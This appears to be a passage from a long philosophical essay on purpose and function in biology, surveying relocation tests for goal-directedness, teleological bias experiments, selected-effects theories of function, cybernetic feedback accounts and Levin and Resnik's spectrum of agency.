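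Retrotransposons are more independent. These are stretches of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, which an enzyme then copies back into DNA elsewhere in the genome. Some carry the instructions for all the proteins this requires, so they can multiply within the cell, and they pass. Others depend on proteins made by their neighbours and pass only while those proteins are present. Bourrat and Barron conclude that a thing is a candidate only relative to an environment.

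Free-living cells pass the test easily. Many cells from animal bodies also pass, since they survive being moved and even grow in a dish, but the long motor neurons of large vertebrates fail. Tissues usually fail. A skin graft, for example, dies unless blood vessels supply it, although planarian flatworms tolerate much more rearrangement. Organs fail unless a surgeon reconnects their vessels and nerves. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. Beekeepers routinely move entire hives, which carry on as before.

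Bourrat and Barron argue that lab-grown meat, a tissue that lives outside any body, is not a counterexample because it lives only in the right vessel with the right supplies. It would die if it were placed at random in the laboratory.

Something that passes the test is a candidate for teleology in a weak sense. They mean that it maintains itself in a way that physics and chemistry could, in principle, explain completely. Strong teleology would involve something that only goals could explain, even in principle, and they think this has no place in biology.

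Their second question concerns the explanation and not the thing. What they call an algorithmic explanation goes through a process step by step without mentioning purposes. A teleonomic one uses a purpose as a summary. A full algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book with fluid dynamics, muscle chemistry and nerve signals, whereas the teleonomic one is that the heart is for pumping blood. Since the heart itself fails the relocation test, this shows that the two questions can have different answers. There are four combinations:

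| | Algorithmic explanation | Teleonomic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a candidate for goals** | The steps of a standard biochemical pathway | A gene "aims" to make copies of itself |
| **Candidate for goals** | The molecular steps by which a bacterium switches its genes on and off | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |

Bourrat and Barron think that much of the confusion about purpose comes from switching between these combinations without noticing. A biologist may start by saying that genes act as if they wanted to spread and end up believing that they really want to. The shorthand can also hide mistakes. Biologists once said that worker bees exist to serve the queen, which made it harder to see that the workers collectively control her.

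The test has some odd results of its own. A worker honeybee placed far from any hive cannot found a new colony, so by this standard the colony is a much better candidate than the worker. Yet a worker searching for flowers is a very clear case of goal-directed behaviour. And a fire moved to another part of a dry forest will keep burning and spread. Bourrat and Barron exclude fires by limiting their proposal to living systems. That is reasonable in a guide for biologists, but it means we cannot use the test to learn what living things have that fires lack.

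Weak teleology also does not obviously support the view that purpose is only a description. A traffic jam is real, even though it consists entirely of cars and drivers and an account of what each driver does could in principle explain it completely. Similarly, a bacterium's ability to maintain itself does not depend on how anyone describes it. Bourrat and Barron decline to decide whether the candidates actually have goals, so a believer in intrinsic purpose could accept their whole scheme and add that some candidates do have goals.

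### How readily people see purposes

If purposes are only in our descriptions, we need to explain why they seem to be in the organisms. Psychologists may have an explanation, since people apparently see purposes even where there are none. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested this on physical scientists at leading American universities, who would be expected to avoid this mistake. The scientists judged explanations true or false, either without a time limit or in about three seconds each. The key explanations gave natural things unwarranted purposes, for example that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

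Scientists in a hurry accepted 14 percentage points more of these, while their accuracy on the control sentences differed by 3 points. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes overall than undergraduates or other adults of their age, but time pressure affected all three groups. In a second study, humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that a long education reduces the tendency, that scientific training in particular does not reduce it further, and that a preference for purposes remains as a default.

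Later experiments found the same effect of speed. Rottman and colleagues (2017) tested adults in China, because its religious and philosophical traditions are so different, and found a difference of 14 points, against 6 for the controls. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, gave nine such sentences to American psychology students. Those who had to answer within two seconds accepted an average of 5.86, and those who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.52. Students who had first read a short text about appropriate and inappropriate uses of teleology accepted fewer than those who had read something unrelated, although the text was meant to make them accept more.

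But the effect may not reveal a hidden belief in purposes. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, point out that people in a hurry may say "true" more often. The control sentences in the earlier studies mixed true statements with false ones. If hurried people say "true" too readily, they will make more mistakes on the false controls but not on the true ones, and averaging the two hides this. In two large online studies, Roberts and colleagues found that the whole effect of speed could be explained by greater acceptance of plainly false statements, such as that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark.

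They also found that the method selects different people for the two conditions, because experimenters discard participants who miss too many deadlines or make too many errors. In an earlier experiment by Roberts, 34 of roughly 83 hurried participants met the criteria, compared with 54 of about 55 who had unlimited time. Davenport and Coley's main comparison counts only the unwarranted purposes, so it does not answer the objection about saying "true".

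The time-pressure studies are therefore weak evidence for a default that education only covers up. There is other evidence that people accept too many purposes when they lack a better explanation. For example, children accept more than adults do, and people with Alzheimer's disease accept more than healthy people of the same age. It is less clear what this shows about people's beliefs. *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013) suggests instead that someone who says that trees make oxygen for animals may be expressing a sense of how living things relate to one another, without believing that anyone designed them to.

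A strong bias toward seeing purpose would weaken one argument that organisms have purposes, which is that they seem so obvious when we watch a spider or a bird. If purposes would seem obvious whether or not they existed, the impression is weak evidence for them. But the bias would not show that organisms have no purposes, just as our tendency to see faces in clouds does not show that there are no faces.

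The kind of purpose in the experiments also matters. Oxygen for the animals and a moon to control the tides benefit something other than the tree or the moon, so they are more like the rain that falls for the corn than the roots that feed the oak. Children may be sensitive to a related difference. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* describes a study in which the psychologist Frank Keil asked seven- and eight-year-olds why plants and emeralds are green. Most preferred the explanation that being green helps there to be more plants, and that emeralds are green because they are made of tiny green parts. If the children saw purposes indiscriminately, they would not have explained the two differently.

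### Does "as if" need a real purpose somewhere?

To describe an oak as if it had a purpose, we have to know what it means for something to have one. Ruse relies on artefacts for this. Nahas objects that artefacts have purposes only because some organisms do, so we cannot use artefacts to explain what it means for an organism to have a purpose.

Ruse's defenders can reply that people have real purposes and oaks do not. We know about purposes from our own plans, and we apply the idea to oaks much as we call a sky threatening. This reply is not circular, but people are organisms, so it gives up the claim that purpose is *only* a way of describing organisms. Ruse's defenders must also say which organisms have real purposes. Perhaps only animals whose brains represent a goal do. If so, having a purpose depends on facts about the animal, and we can reasonably ask whether some simpler fact would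 be enough for a spider or an oak.

Dennett does not have to draw this line, because he treats people the same way as everything else. On his view our own aims derive from natural selection, much as a machine's derive from us, so they are not original either. An objection to this is that people take the intentional stance *in order to* predict things, which is itself a purpose. If every purpose depends on someone's stance, then this one does too, and we seem to need a second observer to give the first one a purpose, and so on without end.

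Dennett has a good reply. A system has goals if someone who took the stance would predict its behaviour well, even if nobody actually takes that stance. This stops the regress, but it also makes the system's goals depend on how it behaves rather than on anyone's description. A salmon turns back upstream whenever the current pushes it off course, whether or not anyone is there to predict it. Dennett himself came to speak of real patterns in behaviour that the stance lets us see. That is a modest form of realism about goals, quite different from saying that they are only a useful fiction.

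### Does "program" bring purpose back?

Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a given end. Such a program seems at first to need no observer, because DNA is a molecule with a definite structure. But the definition refers to an end, and if programs are to explain how living things come to have ends, we must be able to identify a program without already knowing its end.

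A child may be born with a hole in the wall of the heart because of a mutation. The child's DNA helped to cause the hole just as it helped to cause the rest of the heart. If the program is whatever the DNA helps to cause, it was a program for a heart with a hole, and nothing went wrong. To call the hole an error, we have to know what the program was supposed to produce, and we cannot learn that from the chemistry of this child's DNA.

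A cautious biologist could reply that "program" is only a metaphor. Some genes switch others on and off, as in the bacterium with its repressor and its sugar, and one can describe this without mentioning ends or errors. This reply is consistent, but it gives up Mayr's basis for distinguishing programmed processes from those like the fall of a stone, which reaches an end state reliably but only because of physical laws. Mayr would need another way to explain why the turtle on the beach is different from the stone.

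Mayr could instead appeal to his claim that natural selection produced the program. The child has DNA that builds hearts partly because intact hearts kept the child's ancestors alive, and no such history explains the mutation. If that history is the standard, the hole is an error even if nobody describes it as one. But then purposes come from natural selection, and biologists who speak of them are not just using a convenient description.

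## The view that natural selection gives living things their purposes

If living things get their purposes from past selection, those purposes are facts about their ancestry. This has become the orthodox account of function in the philosophy of biology, although it grew out of a formula that does not mention evolution.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. We have hearts because they pump blood, and the pumping results from our having them, so pumping blood is their function. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not why we have noses, so it is not their function. The formula also works for a knife, which is in the kitchen drawer because it cuts.

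Wright wanted one account for artefacts and organs, so he left open how doing Z explains the presence of X. The explanation could involve a maker's plan or natural selection. In 1976 Christopher Boorse pointed out that it could also involve an accident. He imagined a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the scientist breathes the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The break releases the gas, and the break is still there because the gas stopped him from mending it. By Wright's formula, the function of the break is therefore to release the gas, but nobody would say that the break is *for* anything.

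A heart exists today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them breed. The break differs because no earlier breaks led to it by releasing gas.

### Selected effects

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander built this difference into their theories in the 1980s. On their view, a trait's function is its selected effect, which is the effect for which past natural selection favoured it. In Neander's version, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Millikan's version covers anything that is copied from earlier things and exists partly because of what they did, so it applies to words as well as organs.

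Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), combine several such definitions into four conditions, using zebra stripes as an example. Biologists think that stripes deter biting flies. For this to be their function, some ancestral zebras must have had stripes while others did not. The stripes must have made bites less likely, and striped zebras must have left more offspring as a result. Finally, this advantage must have influenced how common stripes are now. If all this happened, we can say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies. This involves no backward causation, because the effect that helps explain today's stripes occurred in earlier generations.

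One objection is that "function" can hardly *mean* "selected effect", because William Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin. Neander replied that she was analysing the concept that modern biologists use. Millikan said that her definition was meant to identify what functions are, as chemists identified water with H2O, and not to analyse anyone's concept. People could recognise water long before they knew its composition. Millikan's reply seems better to me, because it allows Harvey and a modern physiologist to be talking about the same thing.

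### The heart's beat and its sound

A heart pumps blood and makes a sound with every beat, but on this view only pumping is its function, because selection favoured hearts for pumping. An ancestor whose heart pumped silently would have lived as long as any other, whereas one whose heart thumped without moving any blood would have died. The sound is therefore a side effect, even though it occurs as regularly as the pumping.

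The theory also explains how a heart can fail. Its history gives it the function of pumping, even if its present condition prevents it from doing so. The philosopher Justin Garson, the theory's most prominent current defender, compares having a function to being an igneous rock. A rock is igneous because of how it formed, whatever has happened to it since. In the same way, a heart with a hole in its wall is still for pumping. Something can even have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason more sperm exist.

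Paul Davies objected in 2001 that if a heart is by definition something that can pump, then a heart that cannot pump is not a heart, so nothing has malfunctioned. Identifying hearts partly by their structure, as Ema Sullivan-Bissett has proposed, avoids this problem and fits the fact that surgeons can recognise a heart that has stopped.

Some traits have had several functions over time. Feathers may first have spread because they attracted mates, then helped keep animals warm, and later made flight possible. Peter Godfrey-Smith and others therefore define a trait's function by recent selection only, so a feather's function is whatever effect has recently kept feathers in the population.

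### Was Darwin a teleologist?

If this theory is right, it bears on an old dispute about Darwin. Ghiselin thought that Darwin had replaced teleology with "a new way of thinking about adaptation." In 1993 the philosopher James Lennox answered with a paper called *Darwin Was a Teleologist*. His evidence includes Darwin's own language. When the botanist Asa Gray praised Darwin in 1874 for bringing teleology back into natural science, Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him.

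Ghiselin could dismiss this as politeness or habit, but Lennox also had an argument about the explanations themselves. When Darwin explains a trait by selection, the trait's benefit is part of the reason it is there, which is what people have usually wanted from an explanation by ends. Ghiselin can reply that the explanation involves only variation, inheritance, births and deaths, each with ordinary physical causes. The two can agree about how selection works, so much of their dispute is about which explanations should be called "teleological". Lennox seems right that Darwin's explanations share a form with Aristotle's, since both cite what teeth are good for in explaining why animals have them. But Darwin accounted for this by what happened to the animal's ancestors, rather than by the animal's nature as Aristotle did.

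### Functions without purposes

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that theories of this kind try to explain the wrong thing. A physiologist who says that the heart pumps blood is usually explaining how the body delivers oxygen to its tissues, not why animals have hearts. For Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's capacity to pump can be explained in the same way, by what its chambers and valves contribute. A car's pistons also have functions in this sense, and the analysis does not require either the heart or the pistons to have a purpose.

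This makes functions easy to find, perhaps too easy. A body part that contributes to a disease has a function relative to that disease, and the heart's sound has one relative to a doctor's ability to diagnose patients with a stethoscope. Cummins also rejected the demand for an account of malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood lacks that function on his approach. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that adding dysfunction to the account requires reintroducing history.

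Many philosophers conclude that biologists need both notions of function. A palaeontologist may be able to work out what a fossil jaw could do without knowing what selection favoured it for. W. Ford Doolittle showed that confusing the two notions can distort estimates of how much of the human genome is functional, because a stretch of DNA may do something in the cell even if selection never favoured it for doing so. Cummins's notion cannot replace the selection-based one in medicine, where "heart failure" means more than that a heart has stopped contributing to a capacity someone was interested in.

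### When selection is more complicated

Defenders of selected effects say that only their theory lets functions explain why traits exist. Christie and colleagues argue that this is true only when selection is simple. If biting flies also evolved, they might come to specialise in whichever pattern was most common among the animals they feed on. Stripes would then protect zebras only while most of the animals the flies feed on had none. If stripes became common, they would attract flies. The real explanation for the stripes would be their rarity, but by the standard definitions their function would still be to deter flies. Christie and colleagues do not claim that this happened to zebras.

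They do have a real example in the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches have more testosterone and drive black-headed ones away from nest holes. But red-heads also fight each other, which leaves them less time and energy for raising young. Biologists model this with the Hawk–Dove game. Two birds compete for a nest worth V. A hawk takes the whole value from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each. Two hawks fight at a cost C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. If a proportion p of the birds are hawks, the average payoffs are:

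- for a hawk, p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- for a dove, (1 − p)V/2

When the harm from fighting (C) is greater than the value of the nest (V), hawks do as well as the other birds when their share of the population, p, equals V/C. They do better when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population settles there. If C is four times V, a quarter of the birds will be hawks, roughly the proportion of red-heads in the wild.

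By the standard definitions, the red-heads' high testosterone is for winning nest holes. Christie and colleagues object that this does not explain why a quarter of the finches have it, or why the black-heads have not disappeared. Some annual plants raise a similar problem. Half of their seeds might sprout the next year and half the year after, so that a single drought cannot kill them all. We need both the good years and the droughts to explain this staggered sprouting, but Millikan's definition refers only to the conditions in which a trait succeeded.

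Okasha (2022) replies in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* that a function never fully explains a trait. Even in the simplest case, we also need to know how the trait is inherited and what the alternatives were. Purposes are scientifically respectable if someone who knew the full history could work out the function from it. The finches pass this test because selection would soon remove the red-heads if they stopped winning nests. Garson likewise claims only that selected effects are part of the explanation. He mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of males look like females. Their unusual features have functions even though selection keeps these males rare.

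Christie and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say that if being part of the explanation is enough, the heart's sound may have a function after all, because stethoscopes have saved many lives. This does not seem to follow, because selection could have favoured the sound only if people with audible hearts had left more descendants than people with silent ones, and nobody has had a silent heart. In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, Dewey asks the harder question of why we should single out selected effects from everything else in the explanation. One possible answer is that a selected effect is something the trait *does*, unlike the mutation rate or the number of rivals.

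Okasha himself thinks other cases are more damaging. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow and yellow beat orange, so each type spreads until the type that beats it catches up. At any time most males are using a losing strategy. Each strategy has spread in the past because of something it did, so the theory implies that each has a function, but Okasha thinks none does. Nobody knows how common such cases are, but they suggest that the theory should apply only where selection reaches a stable outcome, which still includes hearts, eyes and most of the other standard examples.

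### Selection within a lifetime

The theory also has trouble with things that first arise during an individual's life. The immune system makes antibodies against viruses that no ancestor ever met, and these antibodies seem to have a purpose. Millikan answers that they derive their function from the system that produces them, which does have a history of selection.

Garson prefers to widen the theory so that a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this gives them new functions. Learning by trial and error works in a similar way. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one, and so keep using it. The cry's function is then to attract the father, even if no ancestor ever cried like that. The same reasoning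 might extend to training, if training is a kind of selection.

Critics object that the view would also give purposes to things that have none, such as rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain because they are hard, but their hardness is not for resisting erosion. Garson answered that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and these rocks do not. His critics then imagined rocks that do, such as a pile that the waves grind together. When he added that each member must interact with many others, Peter Schulte described a rockfall in which the rocks keep smashing into one another. Garson now concedes that his theory needs substantial revision.

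He points out that going back to the narrower theory would not solve the problem, because clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split. Yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned. If rocks and crystals have no functions because they are not parts of anything alive, then selection is not enough to give something a purpose, and we need to know what being alive adds.

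### Are these purposes intrinsic?

Unlike the purpose of a knife, selected effects need no designer and do not depend on what anyone thinks about the organism. But they depend completely on the past, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson shows. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home and behaves just as Davidson would have.

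Davidson asked whether Swampman could think or mean anything, but we can also ask whether his heart has a purpose. It pumps blood and keeps him alive. Since he has no ancestors, though, selection has not favoured it, so on the selected-effects theory it is not for pumping. If a clot stopped it, Swampman would die, but the theory implies that nothing would have malfunctioned.

Millikan accepts this, and her comparison with water helps to explain why. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water. Since no Swampman has ever existed, we can learn little from his heart about what biologists refer to when they talk about functions. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of function in biology, but it is less convincing as an answer to whether living things have purposes of their own. A doctor could find Swampman's clot and save him without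 asking about his ancestors, and the clot would be bad for him because of his condition now.

The same question arises for real animals whenever a useful trait first appears. The first striped zebra got fewer bites because of its stripes, but on this theory preventing bites became the purpose of the stripes only in later generations, after selection had favoured them, even though they had worked in exactly the same way from the start. In *Rethinking Functions*, a published exchange about the theory, Hundertmark and colleagues accept that a trait too new for selection to have favoured it has no function. They add that new traits usually arise gradually from older ones that already have functions.

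A selected effect doesn't have to benefit the organism either. Most genes have an even chance of getting into a given sperm or egg, but segregation-distorter genes disrupt the process in their own favour. They have survived because they do this, so the disruption is a selected effect. Buller explains in *Etiological theories* that Godfrey-Smith avoids calling it a function by requiring that a trait also contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it. Even this requires only that the trait helped ancestors survive and breed. Okasha finds the theory attractive partly because it needs no notion of what is good for an organism. Aristotle would have thought this left out the main point, because for him only what is good counts as an end.

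On this theory, purposes also belong to traits before they belong to whole organisms. A stag's antlers have a function, but as Okasha observes, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. But when a swallow flies south, reaching a warmer place is the swallow's goal as well as the goal of its flight. The function of the swallow's heart cannot be restated as something the swallow is trying to do, and a list of the selected effects of all its parts could still leave out where it is going.

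Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over a day. Their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but Okasha thinks selection probably favoured the movement for an accompanying effect, such as avoiding predators. A biologist can test for the goal by moving a lamp and seeing whether the plankton follow the light, but she has to investigate their evolutionary history to find the function.

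## The view that feedback and flexible behaviour are enough for goals

Some scientists and philosophers think that having a goal is just a matter of behaving in the right way, whatever a system is made of and however it came to exist. For example, a biologist can find out where light-following plankton are heading by moving a lamp, without knowing anything about their ancestors.

### Purpose as the correction of error

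This view grew out of a weapons project. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

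Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define behaviour as any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside. They deliberately ignore what is inside the object, so that they can describe animals and machines in the same terms. They then narrow the field in four steps:

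- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a bird that soars on the wind.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for this, so its strike is purposeful but not teleological.
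- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it allows for where the goal is going to be. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards the place that the mouse is about to reach.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "we can interpret" is vague, but argues that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose to drink, not which muscles to contract. That may be true of people, but it does little to show that an amoeba's behaviour has a purpose.

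Their third step is more precise, because it relies on negative feedback. In a system with negative feedback, the distance from the goal at each moment controls what the system does next, so as to reduce that distance. A clock has an extrinsic purpose but no feedback of this kind, because its hands don't move towards a final condition. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have such feedback, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues call machines like it "intrinsically purposeful". So in their view, being designed for a use is not what gives a machine this kind of purpose.

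### A thermostat in numbers

Consider a thermostat that controls both heating and air conditioning, with its dial at 20 degrees. Every ten minutes it measures the room's temperature, T, and warms or cools the room in proportion to the error, which is 20 − T. If we ignore heat that leaks through the walls, the next reading will be:

T + g(20 − T)

Here g stands for how strongly the system responds. If the room starts at 17 degrees, a moderate response and an excessive one produce very different results:

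| Time | g = 0.5 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 10 minutes | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| 20 minutes | 19.25 | 13.25 |
| 30 minutes | 19.6 | 30.1 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error shrinks only if g is between 0 and 2. When g is 0.5, the error halves at each step. When g is 2.5, it changes sign and grows by half, so the room's temperature swings further from 20 degrees each time.

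The second column resembles a medical condition. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may seem normal at rest. But when they carry a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison with machines therefore gave them a hypothesis about how purposeful movement both succeeds and fails.

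A thermostat's behaviour, like that of a salmon that a bear catches on its way upstream, requires no backward causation. The thermostat turns on the heating based only on the current temperature reading and dial setting, so the heating comes on for the same reason even if the power fails before the room reaches 20 degrees.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that people had mistakenly given up purpose when they gave up causes that come after their effects. But they also made the much odder claim that purpose is "quite independent of causality". Nahas considers several readings of this claim and thinks they most likely meant that goals belong to the study of what a system does in its surroundings, while causes belong to the study of its inner workings. On this reading, anyone who worries about backward causation is confusing the two. The thermostat suggests a simpler answer to this worry,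 that the dial setting is an ordinary cause, but we have to look inside the system to give that answer.

### Persistence, plasticity and a ball in a bowl

Over the next two decades, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel, who wrote on cosmic teleology) looked for marks of goal-directedness that did not depend on any particular mechanism. Later writers adopted two of them, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it keeps moving towards its goal, or returns to it, despite disturbances. It is plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different means. A dog shows both when it finds its usual way home blocked and goes round by the road.

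A ball in a bowl is a problem for this view because it seems to show feedback and flexible behaviour too. Wherever we push it, it rolls back and settles at the bottom, but nobody thinks it has the goal of getting there. The 1943 classification excludes the ball because its behaviour is passive. However, as Nahas points out, Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the classification in 1950 to allow for passive behaviour with a purpose, such as the movement of a compass. If a compass needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why the ball doesn't.

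Ernest Nagel gave a better answer by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent. The ball's position on the slope determines both how far it is from the bottom and how hard gravity pulls it back, so one can't change without the other. A mammal's temperature and muscle activity, however, can vary independently. No law of physics requires a cold animal to shiver, and a drug that paralyses its muscles will stop the shivering while the animal stays cold. We can also cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater. Both systems return to their goals only because of how someone or something has connected their parts.

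This answer deals with the ball, but it depends on how a system works inside, so it gives up the idea that we can identify goals from behaviour alone. It also implies that very simple devices have goals, such as a cistern that refills to a fixed level after every flush. A critic will take this as proof that the account is missing something. A defender can accept that cisterns have goals and add that having a goal doesn't require a mind or much else.

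### Food that is not there

Under the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation to some other object or event, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. But a hungry fox may search a field that contains no mice. It then has no mouse to stand in relation to or receive signals from, yet it is looking for food just as much as it would be in a field with mice.

One could again reply by comparing the fox to a thermostat, which can be set to 20 degrees even if the room has never been at that temperature. Similarly, some state of the fox's brain may determine what would end its search, and the fox compares what it finds with that. One could also appeal to plasticity, since the fox would probably eventually catch a mouse if there were one anywhere in the field.

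The second reply is weaker, because many things would end the search. The fox would stop if it found a dead rabbit, but also if it fell into a ditch or became exhausted, though it was not looking for a ditch. To tell goals from mere stopping points, we would have to find out what the fox does after each outcome and when something gets in its way. These experiments are possible, but they may not settle whether the fox is after mice, meat or an end to its hunger.

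The philosopher Richard Taylor was an early critic of the 1943 account, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor, Israel Scheffler and others mostly attacked its decision to treat systems as "black boxes", whose contents do not matter. If Wimsatt is right, their objections have less force against an account that considers a system's internal workings, as the best replies about the ball and the fox both do.

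### Whose goal is it?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a homing torpedo serves a purpose without having one. The people who built and fired it want to sink a ship, but the torpedo itself has nothing to gain and destroys itself if it succeeds. In 1948 Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control in animals and machines. Nahas writes that Jonas and other European critics of cybernetics argued that it neglected the individual organism. On this view, a purpose needs someone in whom it originates and who benefits when it is fulfilled.

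Part of this objection has an answer. Suppose the torpedo turns around and homes in on the ship that fired it. Its builders did not want this, but it corrects its course towards that ship just as it would towards an enemy's. So the torpedo's goal, as defined by its behaviour, cannot simply be its builders' purpose.

But the torpedo's builders would say that it has gone wrong, whereas on the feedback account it is doing perfectly well. Feedback gives us a norm for judging whether a system reaches its setting, but no norm for judging the setting itself. For example, a feverish patient may shiver at 38 degrees because the brain has raised the temperature that the body maintains. In heatstroke, the setting is normal but the body fails to cool itself. The feedback account distinguishes the two conditions but gives us no way to judge whether the higher setting is good for the patient.

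Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, argue that in organisms the goal lies within the organism itself. They give the example of the immune system. When an unfamiliar microbe arrives, certain immune cells begin to mutate the genes for the part of an antibody that binds to it, at about one mutation per thousand base pairs at each cell division, a million times the usual rate. The mutations are random, but they occur only in a tiny part of the genome, so the cells keep everything else that already works. Cells whose antibodies fit the microbe multiply, and the others die.

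Noble and Noble hold that this is just what people mean by a goal-directed system. It senses a challenge, varies its response and keeps what succeeds, and its goal is to protect the organism. Like Okasha, they distinguish the goals of organisms from any goal of evolution itself.

Unlike the torpedo, an organism benefits when its immune system succeeds, but the feedback is not what makes the outcome beneficial. In some autoimmune diseases, much the same process refines antibodies that attack the patient's own tissues, so the patient gets worse even though the feedback works as well as ever. Anyone who thinks that a purpose must be good for its owner therefore needs more than feedback to explain purpose.

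### Levin and Resnik's spectrum

The biologist Michael Levin, who wrote with Dennett about treating cells as agents, accepts that simple systems can have goals. He and the bioethicist David Resnik defend this approach in a two-part paper. In the second part, *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026), they adopt the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. They define an agent as any system that can promote its goals, even if it never reaches them. A human embryo, they say, has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries.

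Agency in this sense comes in degrees and requires at least persistence and plasticity. For Levin and Resnik, plasticity includes being open to a change of goal, as when someone turns a thermostat's dial. A thermostat counts as an agent but a piece of granite does not, so they are not saying that all matter has a mind. They list two dozen further characteristics, including learning, planning, language, consciousness and morality. Roughly, the more of these an agent has, the more intelligent it is.

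Where something belongs on this spectrum tells us how to influence it. We need tools to change what a clock does, but we can reset a thermostat, train a dog or reason with a person. Levin and Resnik think biologists have often treated tissues like clocks when they could have treated them more like thermostats or dogs.

They also compare agents by the size of their goals. An agent's "cognitive light cone" is the region of space and time in which a state of affairs can prompt it to take corrective action. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains the events that a signal from it could reach. A thermostat's cognitive light cone covers one room at the present moment, while that of someone who campaigns to protect a forest for her grandchildren extends over many miles and decades. An astronomer's excludes the distant galaxies she observes, because she doesn't try to change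 them.

The idea is meant to solve a problem with comparing intelligence. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* explains that most definitions of intelligence suit one kind of creature, which makes it hard to compare even a dog with an octopus, let alone with a tissue in a dish. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin uses the idea to describe how goals could have grown during evolution. The pressure to survive would have led from keeping a few internal conditions steady to memory, then to anticipation, and eventually to large-scale goals that belong to a whole system. For example, cells that connect electrically and share signals may together pursue a goal that none of them has alone, such as building a limb of the right shape.

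### Newts, flatworms, eyes and legs

The clearest example of such a goal is found in salamanders, whose cells replace only the missing part of a leg. Newt cells with extra sets of chromosomes are unusually large but still build a body of the right size and shape. Levin and Resnik report that newt cells can form a kidney tubule either by communicating with one another or by bending their internal skeletons. This fits James's definition well, since the result stays the same while the means change.

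Planarian flatworms are another case. Their heads degenerate in water that contains barium, because it blocks a flow of potassium that the cells need. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, after increasing the activity of only a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik say this problem is completely new to the worms. If they are right, past selection cannot have favoured the response because it dealt with barium, although it may have favoured a more general ability that produces the response.

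Levin and Resnik's best-known examples, however, come from frogs, and several involve electricity. A living cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by controlling which charged particles pass through. Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos*, found that in frog embryos this voltage increases strongly where eyes are about to form, usually on the right side first. They then made cells on both sides of the embryo produce an extra channel that reduces the voltage. This mainly affected the right eye, so the voltage appears to influence how eyes develop.

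In another experiment, Pai and others used such a channel to change the voltage of cells elsewhere in the embryo. According to *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change*, this produced well-formed extra eyes throughout the animal. The cells arranged the parts of each eye without the experimenters specifying how.

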